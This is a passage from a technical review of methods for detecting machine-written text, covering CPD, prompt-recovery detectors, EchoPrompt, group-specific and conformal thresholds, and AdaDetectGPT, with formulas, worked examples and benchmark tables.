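CPD = (sum of gains − sum of expected gains) / √(sum of the variances of the gains)

Suppose the full context gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the short context gives them 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Their gains are 0.41, 0 and −1.10, and the expected gain is 0.13. The numerator changes by 0.27 if the first token appears, −0.13 if the second does and −1.23 if the third does. A high total means the text's tokens gain more from the earlier context than expected under the model, which suggests machine writing.

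Tang and colleagues compared CPD with older scores on their three benchmarks, using Falcon models and no prompts. The first three columns give AUROCs, and the last gives the average share of machine-written texts caught with a false positive rate of at most 5%.

| Score | GEN | DetectRL-X | HART | Machine texts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 11% |
| Binoculars | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.91 | 40% |
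| Fast-DetectGPT, two models | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 42% |
| TempTest | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 39% |
| NTS | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 45% |
| Lastde++ | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 47% |
| CPD | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 80% |

CPD's mean AUROC is 94.80%, almost 17 points higher than the next best, NTS. Much of this comes from subtracting the expected gain. Without that step, the AUROCs fall to between 58% and 66%. Dividing by the standard deviation barely changes the ranking.

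The numerator is also the difference between two simpler scores, one for each context. The full-context score is the same deviation that Fast-DetectGPT measures with a single model. On DetectRL-X, each score has an AUROC of 0.72 on its own, but their difference reaches 0.92 because the subtraction cancels variation they share. On GEN, the full-context score is worse than guessing, at 0.42, and most of the combined score's performance comes from the short-context score, which reaches 0.93 on its own.

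CPD's threshold also transferred better than the older ones. With the threshold set on GEN, CPD flagged at most 7% of human texts on any of the three benchmarks, and still caught 70% of machine texts on DetectRL-X and 92% on HART. But at the same threshold it caught only 23% of machine texts in Arabic and 21% in Russian, perhaps because Falcon-7B, the scoring model, predicts text in those languages less accurately.

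The weak case in English is GPT-OSS-20B. Plain log-likelihood almost always ranks its texts as more human than human-written ones. CPD does much better, with an AUROC of 0.78, but catches only 37% of the model's texts at a 5% false positive rate. NTS catches 60%, possibly because it uses an absolute value and so can give high scores to text that is far more surprising than expected.

Tang and colleagues didn't vary the decoding settings, and nothing in the formula guarantees that CPD is robust to such changes. In the example above, the average contribution per token is 0.16 for text generated at T = 0.5, 0 at T = 1 and −0.15 at T = 2, compared with 0.21, 0 and −0.19 for Fast-DetectGPT's numerator. Temperature therefore shifts CPD in the same direction as the older scores. Part of the temperature effect cancels when the two contexts favour the same tokens, but measuring how much this helps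 in real text would require a test like that of Dubois and colleagues.

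## Scoring the text with a known, recovered or generic prompt

A detector can add a prompt before the text when scoring it, instead of normalising the score to work around the missing prompt. If the real prompt is known, as when a teacher knows the essay question, the detector can use that. Otherwise, a language model can guess the prompt from the text, or the detector can use the same generic prompt for every text.

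| Prompt | What the detector needs | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | The question and sample answers to it | Surprisal given the question | Students may add instructions of their own |
| Recovered | A model that guesses the prompt | Entropy or surprisal given the guess, or similarity to a text regenerated from it | The guess comes from the text, so it also fits human writing |
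| Generic | One fixed opening and two related models | Difference in log-probability between the models | The opening contains nothing about the topic |

### When the question is known

Exams are the clearest case of a known prompt. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) uses essays that models wrote from two published questions for the GRE, a graduate admissions test, with only a request for about 500 words added to each. If students prompt a model the same way, the examiner has almost the whole prompt.

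The detector places the question before the answer, runs the scoring model over both, and averages the surprisal of the answer's tokens only. It must do the same for human answers, because the question makes those more predictable too. Taguchi and colleagues included the prompt only when scoring machine texts, so their near-perfect result can't show how well detection would work if human texts were scored the same way.

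Including the prompt improves detection only if it further separates human from machine text. Ashkenazi, Brenner and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Code via Approximated Task Conditioning*, treating human and machine texts alike. They used 500 beginner Python problems from the MBPP benchmark and 500 story ideas, and measured average entropy with the model that had written the machine versions. Without the problem or story idea, the entropies of human and machine code largely overlapped, while those of the stories were easier to tell apart. Including it separated human from machine text better in both cases. However, all the texts were only 200 characters long, and a prompt matters most at the start of a text, so the benefit for a 500-word essay could be much smaller.

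### A baseline for each question

Some questions lead to more predictable answers than others, even when the question is included in the scoring. Suppose log-perplexities given the question are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3, and a teacher uses answers to an open question to set a threshold of 2.41. The averages in this example are invented.

| Question | Human average | Machine average | Human answers flagged | Machine answers caught |
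|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 2.9 | 2.2 | 5% | 76% |
| Narrow | 2.3 | 1.6 | 64% | 99.7% |

The threshold works for the open question but would wrongly flag most human answers to the narrow one.

A survey, *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), suggests that an instructor give a language model the exam question many times beforehand, then measure how similar each submission is to the machine answers. The instructor can also use machine answers to set a surprisal threshold. In the example, the threshold for the open question is 0.21 above the machine average. If machine answers to the narrow question average 1.6, a threshold 0.21 higher, at 1.81, again flags 5% of human answers and catches 76% of machine ones.

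This works only if the gap between human and machine answers is the same for both questions. Checking that requires human answers, such as ones written before chatbots existed. The instructor's model and settings also need to resemble the students'. If the students' machine answers average 0.3 higher than the instructor's samples, the detector catches 38% of them. If the instructor's samples average 0.3 too high instead, the threshold rises to 2.11 and the detector flags 26% of human answers.

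### Guessing the prompt and writing the text again

An early method for unknown prompts comes from Yu, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *DPIC*. It has three steps.

1. A language model, either ChatGPT or the open-weight Vicuna-7B, reads the text and writes a question that it could be answering.
2. The same model answers that question at a temperature of 0.2.
3. An encoder turns each text into a list of 4,096 numbers, and a trained classifier uses both lists to decide whether the original is machine-written.

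Yu and colleagues trained a classifier to compare a text with a new answer generated from a guessed prompt. The new answer should resemble the text more closely if a machine wrote the text. They trained the classifier on answers to everyday and specialist questions, then tested it on news, stories and biomedical answers. When ChatGPT guessed the prompts, the average AUROC was 0.97 for texts by GPT-4 and 0.99 for texts by Claude 3 Opus, compared with 0.82 and 0.96 for plain log-likelihood.

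Training accounts for much of this improvement. Yu and colleagues also tested DNA-GPT, an older method that cuts a text in half, has a model complete the first half, and compares the completion with the original. On GPT-4 texts, adding a trained classifier to DNA-GPT raised its AUROC from 0.55 to 0.86. Regenerating the whole text from a guessed question raised it further, to 0.97. The DPIC classifier also takes the numbers for the original text as input, so it can learn signs of machine writing that have nothing to do with the prompt. Its AUROC on ChatGPT stories fell from 0.98 to 0.90 when its input was only the absolute differences between the two lists.

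One of Yu and colleagues' examples shows how much a guessed question depends on the text. The original question asked for an explanation of a spatial index. The human answer described spatial databases, so the model guessed a question about them. ChatGPT's answer kept to the topic, and the guessed question repeated a long phrase from it. This dependence may be why texts regenerated from guessed questions resembled GPT-4's and Claude 3's answers more than texts regenerated from the real questions did. Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to short questions, which leave a lot open. This is also a problem for a baseline built from a known question. The researchers made the comparison only for machine answers, so it's unclear how much guessing the question increases the similarity for human answers.

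Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *IPAD*, trained a model on 45,400 examples specifically to guess prompts. On a similarity measure with a maximum of 1, its guesses scored 0.69 against the real prompts for machine essays and 0.57 for human essays. DPIC's method scored 0.46 and 0.42.

Better guesses of the prompt didn't make a simple threshold reliable. Chen and colleagues regenerated each essay from its guessed prompt and chose the similarity threshold that best separated human essays from machine ones. It caught 95% of machine essays but also flagged 39% of human ones. ChatGPT did worse when asked to judge the essays, flagging 67% of human essays with one instruction and 88% with another. A student's essay is usually a plausible answer to a question guessed from it. A model trained to compare the original and regenerated essays caught every machine essay and flagged only 0.3% of human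 ones, but its training data came from the same collection as the test essays.

### How accurate are the guesses?

Give, Zaoral and Bruno (2024), in *Uncovering Hidden Intentions*, rated 50 prompts recovered by their best model. They judged 60% to be correct or nearly so and fewer than 5% to be irrelevant or invalid. All the texts came from one small model, Mistral-7B-Instruct. Creative writing was the hardest category. Some recovered prompts had the right topic but the wrong request. For the trick question "How many months have 28 days?", the recovered prompt was a question about the number of days in each month.

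More recent methods aim to recover the exact prompt. Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026), in *PTP*, train a model to predict the previous token instead of the next one, so it can work backwards from a response to the prompt. They report that it also works on responses from models other than the one it was trained to invert. Exact recovery is limited as a tool for detection because the detector will produce a prompt even when a human text had none.

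### Inferring the task behind a program

Guessing the prompt works well for code because one sentence can often describe everything a short program does. Ashkenazi and colleagues' detector, Approximated Task Conditioning (ATC), uses such a sentence to score the code directly.

1. CodeLlama, an open-weight model for programming, reads the code and writes a one-line task that could have produced it. The detector can repeat this step to get several versions of the task.
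2. The detector places each task before the code and computes the model's entropy at every code token. Comments remain in the context but don't count towards the score.
3. It averages the entropies over all the tokens and tasks. A score above the threshold means human.

ATC score = average over tasks and code tokens of entropy(next token | task, code so far)

Unlike Binoculars, ATC doesn't compare entropy with observed surprisal. The table gives average AUROCs for seven generators on APPS, a benchmark of harder Python problems, with the 13-billion-parameter CodeLlama as the scoring model.

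| Score | Without a task | With one guessed task |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Entropy | 0.48 | 0.91 |

Adding a task turns entropy from a useless score here into the better one. ATC also does much better than plain log-probability on C++ programs. On those written by the 13-billion-parameter CodeLlama, ATC with four guessed tasks has an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.69 for log-probability. This test has only 152 problems. The scoring model was a smaller CodeLlama, but the averages across all seven generators are similar, at 0.95 and 0.68, so the shared model family doesn't explain the result.

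Scoring code with the real task works little better than scoring it with a guessed one. With the smaller CodeLlama as the scoring model, the AUROC was 0.920 with the real task and 0.919 with a guess on the beginner problems, and 0.925 and 0.901 on APPS. One APPS problem tells a story about rebel spaceships guarding bases, but the program only has to check whether two numbers are equal. The guess leaves out the story and describes the check. Given that description, most of the scoring model's remaining uncertainty is about how the programmer wrote the code. A one-line guess at an essay's prompt would not specify the arguments and examples, so these results may not apply to prose.

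Ashkenazi and colleagues generated most of their code samples at T = 0.7 and top-p 0.95, then tested other temperatures on the beginner problems. ATC's AUROC declined slightly as the temperature rose, which suggests that its ranking is fairly robust for code. A fixed threshold could still fail, because higher temperatures produce more unusual tokens, which tend to raise the entropy of the positions that follow and would move machine-written code towards the human side. In the main tests, the best version of ATC caught 84% of machine-written programs at a threshold that allowed 10% false positives, a rate that would be far too high for accusing students.

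### Does the recovered prompt have to be right?

A newer detector suggests that part of the benefit comes from having any prompt at all. In *Robust LLM-Generated Text Detection through Matched Conditional-Response Probing* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a small language model writes a title for each text, then scores the text with and without that title. A trained classifier combines the change in surprisal with how well the text predicts the title and how much attention the model pays to the title while processing the text.

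On rewritten, polished and expanded texts from three chat models, the detector's average F1 was 94.0. Hao and colleagues then replaced the titles.

| Title | F1 |
|---|---|
| Written for the text | 94.0 |
| Random words | 90.8 |
| Another text's title | 90.7 |
| Corrupted version of the right title | 90.2 |

Using the right title therefore adds only three to four points. The choice of scoring model matters more, since replacing Phi-3.5-mini with Llama-3-8B lowered the F1 to 83.7. The detector is also slow, at about three seconds per document.

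### EchoPrompt's generic opening

EchoPrompt, which Bao and colleagues published in August 2026, uses a generic opening instead of guessing the prompt. The opening comes from their experiment on prompt effects and presents the text as an AI assistant's response to a user's request. The method requires two versions of one model, the base model and the chat model made from it.

1. The chat model scores the text with the opening in front.
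2. The base model scores the text alone.
3. The detector subtracts the second log-probability from the first at each token and averages the differences.

For a text of n tokens, starting from the second:

EchoPrompt score = (sum of [ln p_chat(token | opening, text so far) − ln p_base(token | text so far)]) / (n − 1)

A high score indicates machine writing. If the chat model gives "crucial" a probability of 0.08 and the base model gives it 0.02, the word adds 1.39 to the sum. If they give "handy" probabilities of 0.004 and 0.01 respectively, it subtracts 0.92.

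The sum is a log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the text is under the chat model than under the base model. If people wrote exactly as the base model predicts, human text would have an expected score of zero or less. Text sampled from the chat model at T = 1, with the same opening, would have an expected score of zero or more.

Temperature still affects the score. Suppose the chat model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the base model gives them 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The average score per token for text sampled from the chat model is 0.29 at T = 0.5, 0.13 at T = 1 and −0.02 at T = 2. For text that follows the base model, standing in for human text, it is −0.17. In this example, machine text scores higher than human text at all three temperatures, but a threshold of 0.1 would miss most long texts generated at T = 2. Bao and colleagues didn't test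 temperature separately.

With Llama-3-8B, EchoPrompt had a mean AUROC of 95.56% on five test sets. The next best zero-shot detector, IRM, which also compares a chat model with its base version, had 94.87%. The difference was larger at a false-positive rate of 1%, where EchoPrompt detected 81.86% of machine texts and IRM detected 73.11%. EchoPrompt's detection rate was about 90% on each of the three DetectRL test sets, but about 70% on the other two, RealDet and RAID. Those two had 1,000 human texts each, so only about ten high-scoring human texts determined each threshold.

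### What a generic opening can't restore

The opening contains no specific topic, so "capybara" is about as improbable with it as without it. Subtracting the base model's log-probability removes most of this problem. If the chat model and the base model both give the word a probability of 0.00002, it adds nothing to the score. The subtraction doesn't help if an unusual request produces text, such as rough notes or dialect, that the chat model gives a lower probability than the base model does.

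Several prompt changes had little effect on detection in Bao and colleagues' tests. The AUROC was above 0.99 when models continued a review from a human-written first sentence, and 0.97 when they had human examples to imitate. It fell to 0.83 for a mixture of older models, including GPT-2 and GPT-3, that were not writing as chat assistants.

A detector that looks for assistant-style answers might also flag people who write that way. Bao and colleagues checked this with 3,000 pairs of human and ChatGPT answers to the same questions and got an average AUROC of 0.99. They had chosen the opening using other answers from the same collection, so the test was not entirely independent. ChatGPT's style was also easier to recognise in 2023, when the collection appeared.

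The choice of scoring models has a larger effect. The table gives mean AUROCs over the five test sets.

| Scoring models | EchoPrompt | IRM | Binoculars | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

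The headline results come from the best of the seven model pairs that Bao and colleagues tried. With the Qwen2.5-3B pair, plain log-likelihood beats EchoPrompt, even though they used that pair to choose the opening. Removing the opening still lowered the AUROC on DetectRL samples, by 13 to 15 points with Qwen2.5-3B and by 5 to 6 with Llama-3.1-8B. The clause about responding to a user's request contributed the most.

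EchoPrompt had a mean F1 of 92.0, against 89.3 for IRM, but these scores are a limited guide to how well it would work in practice, because Bao and colleagues tried every threshold on the labelled test scores and reported the best F1 for each test set. Someone checking new texts must choose a threshold in advance. Bao and colleagues also report that the best threshold stays fairly stable across scoring models and text lengths, but only after they divide it by the spread of scores within the human and machine groups. Calculating that spread requires texts whose origin is already known.

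## Separate thresholds for different groups of texts

A detector can keep the same score but use a different threshold for each group of texts, such as short answers, news articles or essays on a particular question. This helps when some kinds of writing are more predictable than others, whether a person or an AI writes them.

The earlier example had an open question and a narrow one with more predictable answers. If each receives half of the answers, a single threshold that flags 5% of all human answers lies at a log-perplexity of about 1.91.

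| Thresholds | Human answers flagged, open | Human answers flagged, narrow | Machine answers caught, open | Machine answers caught, narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, at 1.91 | 0.05% | 10% | 17% | 85% |
| Two, at 2.41 and 1.81 | 5% | 5% | 76% | 76% |

With one threshold, nearly all the false positives are students' answers to the narrow question, and most machine answers to the open question go undetected. A separate threshold for each question spreads the false positives evenly and raises overall detection from 51% to 76%.

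### A threshold for each type of homework question

HowkGPT, a homework detector from 2023, was an early attempt to use separate thresholds for different groups of texts. Vasilatos and colleagues collected ten questions from each of 32 university courses, with three student answers and three ChatGPT answers to each question. The professors labelled each question by the kind of knowledge it required, such as factual or procedural, and by the task it set, such as remembering, analysing or creating.

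Vasilatos and colleagues used 90% of the answers to find the best GPT-2 perplexity threshold for each type of question. They judged thresholds by the same criteria as for their single threshold, the F1 score and balanced accuracy (the average share of correct labels). They also repeated the search without questions involving maths or code, because answers to those questions look much alike whoever writes them.

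| Question type | All questions, balanced accuracy | All questions, F1 | No maths or code, balanced accuracy | No maths or code, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 19.0 | 19.0 | 19.0 | 19.0 |
| Procedural | 19.5 | 22.0 | 19.0 | 18.5 |
| Analyse | 17.5 | 25.5 | 27.0 | 27.0 |
| Create | 15.5 | 31.5 | 25.0 | 25.0 |

For "create" questions, the threshold rises from 15.5 to 31.5 when the criterion for choosing it changes, even though the answers stay the same. Excluding maths and code, the thresholds for different question types vary less, from 18.5 to 27, so much of the apparent difference between types could be noise.

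The accuracy figures are also uncertain. On the full data, separate thresholds did not improve accuracy for conceptual or procedural questions and improved it very little for factual ones. After excluding maths and code, Vasilatos and colleagues report gains in balanced accuracy of 4.3 points for conceptual questions, 3.7 for factual and 8.1 for procedural. It isn't clear from the paper whether these are gains over a single threshold or over the same question type in the full data. If the comparison is with the full data, removing the hardest questions may explain most of the gains.

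The test set was also only ten per cent of the data, or about 190 answers spread over all the types. On the full data, switching between the two criteria changed accuracy by 5.26 points for "analyse", 4.55 for "remember" and 5.88 for "create", the same changes that a single answer makes in groups of 19, 22 and 17. For "analyse" questions, removing maths and code cut accuracy by about 19 or 26 points, depending on the criterion.

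A teacher knows what type of question an answer belongs to, but a detector that receives only the answer has to infer the type. HowkGPT includes a classifier to do this, but its developers disabled it by default because they had too little data to train it well.

### FairOPT and its 60 groups

More recently, Jung, Fuertes-Panizo and colleagues (2026) used an optimisation algorithm to choose the thresholds in *Group-Adaptive Threshold Optimization for Robust AI-Generated Text Detection*, first released in 2025. They started from the observation that detectors flag short human texts more often than long ones. They sorted texts into 60 groups by length (three bands), formality (two levels), sentiment (positive or negative) and "writing style", for which a classifier assigned each text one of five personality traits.

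Their method, FairOPT, aims to treat the groups alike. It uses five measures, including the false-positive rate, the share of texts flagged and the share of flags that are correct. For each measure,

gap = highest value in any group − lowest value in any group

The stated objective is to choose the 60 thresholds that minimize the largest of the five gaps. The algorithm works on detectors that output the probability that a text is machine-written, so a higher threshold flags fewer texts.

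1. Every group starts with the same threshold, such as 0.5.
2. For each group, the algorithm computes a loss: minus the group's accuracy, plus a penalty if its F1 score is below a minimum of 0.25.
3. It tries slightly higher and slightly lower thresholds, and moves a small step in the direction that reduces the loss.
4. It repeats this until the thresholds settle, every group meets minimum standards for accuracy and F1, and no gap exceeds 0.2. It can also stop early if progress stalls.

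The algorithm uses the gaps between groups only in its last step, to help decide when to stop. Nothing in the loss reduces these gaps.

Jung and colleagues learned the thresholds from the scores of one RoBERTa-based detector, then tested them on nine detectors. Compared with a threshold of 0.5 for everyone, the average gap fell from 0.89 to 0.61, and the gap in false-positive rates fell from 0.95 to 0.43. Average accuracy barely moved, from 63.8% to 63.4%. (The abstract puts the reduction in gaps at 27.4%, although these averages imply 31%.)

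The learned thresholds suggest that false-positive rates became more similar across groups because the detectors flagged very little text in any group. All 60 thresholds lie between 0.936 and 0.998, much stricter than 0.5. A detector that flags almost nothing has a false-positive rate close to zero in every group, but it also misses most machine text. The average F1 fell from about 0.51 to 0.39, and on texts from the MAGE benchmark the RoBERTa detector's F1 fell from 0.43 to 0.07.

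Average accuracy held up only because three of the nine detectors had been worse than guessing. One of them, E5LoRA, labelled 28% of the MAGE texts correctly at a threshold of 0.5. With the new thresholds, it detected no machine-written texts, but its accuracy rose to 49% because about half the texts were human. For the six detectors that had done better than guessing on MAGE, average accuracy fell from 76% to 71%. Jung and colleagues didn't compare the 60 thresholds with a single threshold of about 0.98, which would have been a fair test.

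The groups are also small, averaging about 40 human texts each in a test set of 4,779 texts. The highest and lowest of 60 such rates would differ greatly by chance, even if the detector treated every group identically.

### Conformal thresholds

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for keeping an error rate below a chosen limit. *Reliably Bounding False Positives* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) applies it to detectors of machine text. The method is a more exact way to set a threshold from human texts alone, and it works with any detector score.

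1. Score n human texts so that a higher score means more machine-like. For perplexity, this only requires a minus sign.
2. Choose α, the highest acceptable false-positive rate.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score at position k, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up:

k = ⌈(n + 1) × (1 − α)⌉

4. Flag a new text if its score is above the threshold.

Suppose a university has 999 essays from before chatbots existed and wants to flag at most 1% of human essays. Then k = 1,000 × 0.99 = 990, so the threshold is the 990th score, and nine of the old essays score above it. The detector therefore flags any essay with a perplexity below the tenth-lowest in the sample.

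A student hands in an essay written without a language model. If it comes from the same population as the old essays, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The detector flags it only if it lands in the top ten, which has a probability of exactly 1%. This result doesn't depend on the shape of the score distribution or on how well the score detects AI-written text.

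The "+ 1" in the formula accounts for the new essay. With 1,000 old essays, letting 1% of them (ten) exceed the threshold would give an expected false-positive rate of 11 in 1,001, or 1.1%. The correction matters more for smaller samples. A cap of 1% requires at least 99 human texts, because with fewer the formula gives a rank higher than the number of texts. The 0.01% rate that Hans and colleagues aimed for requires at least 9,999.

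The 1% is an average over all the samples the university might have drawn. Any one set of 999 essays may contain unusually many or few predictable ones, and the threshold set from it then stays fixed. If there are no tied scores, 95% of such samples give a threshold with a true false-positive rate between about 0.5% and 1.7%. With 99 essays, the range is 0.03% to 3.7%.

The guarantee doesn't cover machine text. Like the human-only threshold in the normal-distribution example, a conformal threshold can catch most texts generated at T = 0.7 but miss most generated at T = 0.9. A teacher can't tell from the calibration sample whether the threshold will catch most machine texts or miss most of them.

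### One threshold per length band

In Zhu and colleagues' tests, a single conformal threshold kept false positives below the cap, but it missed much of the machine-written text when the cap was low. Longer texts tended to get more machine-like scores, so long human texts pushed the threshold up and short machine texts rarely reached it.

Their solution, multiscaled conformal prediction, groups the human texts by length into bands 100 tokens wide and applies the formula within each band. A new text gets the threshold for its length band. Since a detector can measure length without knowing who wrote the text, the cap holds in every band and therefore overall.

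Zhu and colleagues calibrated on 5,000 human texts from each benchmark and tested on 2,500 human and 2,500 machine texts from the same benchmark. The table shows the share of machine texts caught when the false-positive rate was capped at 1%.

| Score | RAID, one threshold | RAID, length bands | MAGE, one threshold | MAGE, length bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 19.4% | 32.2% | 49.8% | 53.1% |
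| Fast-DetectGPT | 64.7% | 64.7% | 57.0% | 65.9% |
| Binoculars | 67.5% | 70.3% | 56.0% | 75.8% |

The gains from length bands are uneven and mostly disappear when the cap is looser. At a 10% cap, Binoculars did slightly worse on MAGE with bands than without. Plain log-likelihood gained the most on RAID but still missed two-thirds of the machine texts there. Length bands remove variation in the scores due to text length, but RAID scores still vary because the dataset mixes generators and decoding settings.

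Banded thresholds can also beat a single threshold chosen to maximise F1. On RealDet, Zhu and colleagues' collection of 15 kinds of writing, the best single threshold for Fast-DetectGPT gave an F1 of 83.2 with 9.2% false positives, while banded thresholds gave an F1 of 85.9 with 2.0% false positives.

Narrower bands fit the scores more closely but leave fewer human texts in each. If the lengths are evenly spread, dividing 5,000 texts into ten bands leaves about 500 in each, which is more than the 199 needed for a cap of 0.5%. In the tests, bands up to 200 tokens wide worked well, but detection dropped with bands 500 tokens wide.

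The guarantee also depends on new human texts resembling the calibration sample. Zhu and colleagues tested this by calibrating Binoculars on one collection of texts and applying it to others. Thresholds set on BBC news, paper abstracts or answers from a Reddit forum gave relatively high false-positive rates on the other collections. Thresholds set on broader collections transferred better, though not perfectly.

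### Short texts in Kazakh

*Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (Ozaman, October 2026) tested length-specific thresholds in Kazakh, which the main commercial detectors don't list as a supported language. Ozaman collected 3,811 human passages from before ChatGPT and machine text from nine generators. The main detector was a trained classifier.

The classifier was more likely to label short texts as machine-written, partly because the machine texts in its training data were shorter than the human ones. At its default threshold of 0.5, it flagged 7.6% of full human passages but 24.4% of human passages cut to 50 words. Ozaman then retrained it on texts of matched length and compared two thresholds for the 50-word excerpts.

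| Threshold set on | Human excerpts flagged | Machine excerpts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Full-length human texts | 3.6% | 94.2% |
| Human texts cut to 50 words | 1.3% | 67.3% |

The new threshold wrongly flagged about nine fewer of the 394 human excerpts, but it missed another quarter of the machine excerpts. Separate thresholds lowered detection here but raised it in Zhu and colleagues' tests, because the single threshold had been too lenient for Ozaman and too strict for short texts for Zhu and colleagues. In both cases, the ranking of texts within a length band stayed the same.

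Ozaman set the classifier's thresholds on 391 human passages. According to the study, a nominal 1% cap on false positives would give a true rate averaging 1.3% across samples of that size, and between 0.4% and 2.6% for 95% of them. The conformal formula would have chosen a stricter threshold, with an expected rate of about 0.8%, but the true rate would still vary widely between samples.

A threshold can also keep false positives low while catching almost no machine text. Ozaman tested scores that need no training, setting their thresholds on all the human training passages. At a nominal 1% false-positive rate, plain log-likelihood caught between 0% and 11% of the machine passages from the four main generators, depending on which of eight scoring models it used. Binoculars caught 50% with its best pair of models. These thresholds limited false positives roughly as a cap requires, since no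 score flagged more than 3.9% of human test passages, but most of the detectors would miss too much machine text to be useful.

A calibration sample has to be clean as well as large. When Ozaman, a native speaker, checked 52 of the human passages, only 33 were valid examples of normal Kazakh writing. Most of the others were cut off, broken or apparently machine-translated. A threshold set on such passages limits false positives for text of similar quality, but may not do so for a student's essay.

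### Choosing a detector from a cap

A cap on false positives can also help a buyer choose between detectors. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) calls this a policy cap. The buyer decides what share of human texts a detector may flag, adjusts each detector's threshold to meet that limit on a sample of relevant texts, and then compares how many machine texts each one misses. This avoids comparing raw thresholds, which mean different things for different detectors.

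Jabarian and Imas tried this on 1,992 human passages from six genres, each matched with machine versions by four models. With false positives capped at 0.5% to 1%, Pangram's miss rate hardly changed. At a cap of 0.01%, Pangram still missed about 1% of the texts from most of the models, while GPTZero and OriginalityAI missed many more than they did at 1%. An open-source RoBERTa detector missed most machine texts under every cap.

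The sample is too small to support the strictest cap, 0.01%. One false positive in 1,992 is already 0.05%, so that cap allows none. Even a detector with no false positives in this sample could have an actual false positive rate of 0.15%.

Jabarian and Imas also found the best threshold for each genre, this time by maximising the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate.

| Genre | OriginalityAI | Pangram |
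|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | 0.326 | 0.002 |
| News | 0.429 | 0.236 |
| Résumés | 0.720 | 0.999 |
| Novels | 0.003 | 1.000 |

Pangram's best thresholds differ widely between groups of texts, but the differences have little effect on its accuracy. When a detector scores nearly all human texts close to 0 and nearly all machine texts close to 1, almost any threshold in between works, and a few unusual texts determine which one is best. At every fixed threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, Pangram flagged at most 0.1% of human texts and missed at most 3.8% of any model's texts.

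Genre does matter for OriginalityAI. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, it missed 37% of the texts by Claude Opus 4. With a separate threshold for each genre, it missed 0.2% of that model's novel excerpts and at most 4.4% of its texts in any other genre. But its false-positive rate was then as high as 2.2% in some genres, compared with 0.1% overall at 0.5. This is the clearest evidence here that separate thresholds can make a detector work when its score ranks texts well within each group.

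The result probably overstates how well the method works, because Jabarian and Imas chose the thresholds on the same texts they used for testing. They also generated all the machine texts at a temperature of 0.7, with one prompt that asked for the content and structure of a human original in new words. It is unknown how well these thresholds would work at another temperature or with a looser prompt.

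### Why prompts and temperatures can't define the groups

All these methods group texts by something the user can see or already knows, such as length, genre, language or the homework question. Decoding settings can't be used this way because only machine-generated texts have them. To apply a separate threshold to texts generated at T = 0.9, the user would first have to know which texts a machine had written, which would make the threshold unnecessary.

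Applying the T = 0.9 threshold to every text flags far more human writing as AI-written. Estimating the temperature from the text doesn't solve the problem either, because human and machine texts can overlap on that score too.

A teacher may know only part of the prompt. They can set a threshold for a particular essay question, but they don't know whether a student also asked the model for an outline, a richer vocabulary or a second draft. These requests can change the essay's perplexity, so two machine-written essays on the same question, with the same length and formal style, can fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

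Adding more visible groups doesn't reveal these differences, and it uses up calibration texts quickly. With 60 groups like FairOPT's, a conformal cap of 1% would need at least 5,940 human texts, even if spread evenly. At that minimum, the most machine-like human text in each group would set that group's threshold.

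## Detectors trained on varied prompts and decoding settings

A detector doesn't need the prompt or the temperature if it is trained on texts generated with many prompts and decoding settings. Some researchers still use a language model's token probabilities but train a detector to weigh them. Others train a classifier directly on the text.

### Learning how much each probability counts

Fast-DetectGPT compares a token's log-probability with the value the scoring model expects. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaDetectGPT*, first pass each log-probability through a learned function w:

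AdaDetectGPT score = (sum of [w(ln p(token)) − expected w]) / √(sum of the variances of w)

The function is a smooth curve fitted to human texts. The method compares the tokens people used with the tokens the scoring model would have sampled in the same places, and picks the curve that separates the two most clearly relative to their spread. It doesn't need machine-written texts because it uses the scoring model's probabilities instead.

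Zhou and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a language of two tokens, where w can only reverse the direction of the score because dividing by the spread cancels any rescaling. With three tokens, w can do much more. Suppose the model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and people use them 65%, 20% and 15% of the time. People use both the most likely and the least likely token more often than the model expects, and these two differences nearly cancel in the average log-probability, so over 100 tokens the average human and machine scores are only 0.36 standard deviations apart. The best choice of w, which gives the middle token the highest value, puts them 2.5 standard deviations apart.

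AdaDetectGPT also sets its threshold from theory. Its score, like Fast-DetectGPT's, has a mean of about 0 and a standard deviation of about 1 if the scoring model wrote the text at T = 1, and is roughly normally distributed for long texts. A threshold of −1.645 therefore misses about 5% of machine texts. Unlike a conformal threshold, it does not limit the rate of false accusations.

The guarantee also depends on the temperature. In the earlier example of 100 three-token choices, with w left out, the threshold that misses 5% of texts at T = 1 would miss about 93% at T = 2. The guarantee can also fail for text from a different generator, and Zhou and colleagues prove it only when the scoring model is also the generator.

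The improvement in ranking is modest. When five older models each scored their own texts, the average AUROC rose from 0.86 to 0.89 on Wikipedia-style text, from 0.89 to 0.92 on stories and from 0.80 to 0.84 on news. The paper reports gains of up to 37%, measured as a share of the remaining gap to a perfect AUROC. When Gemma models scored GPT-4o's texts, the average rose from 0.957 to 0.959.

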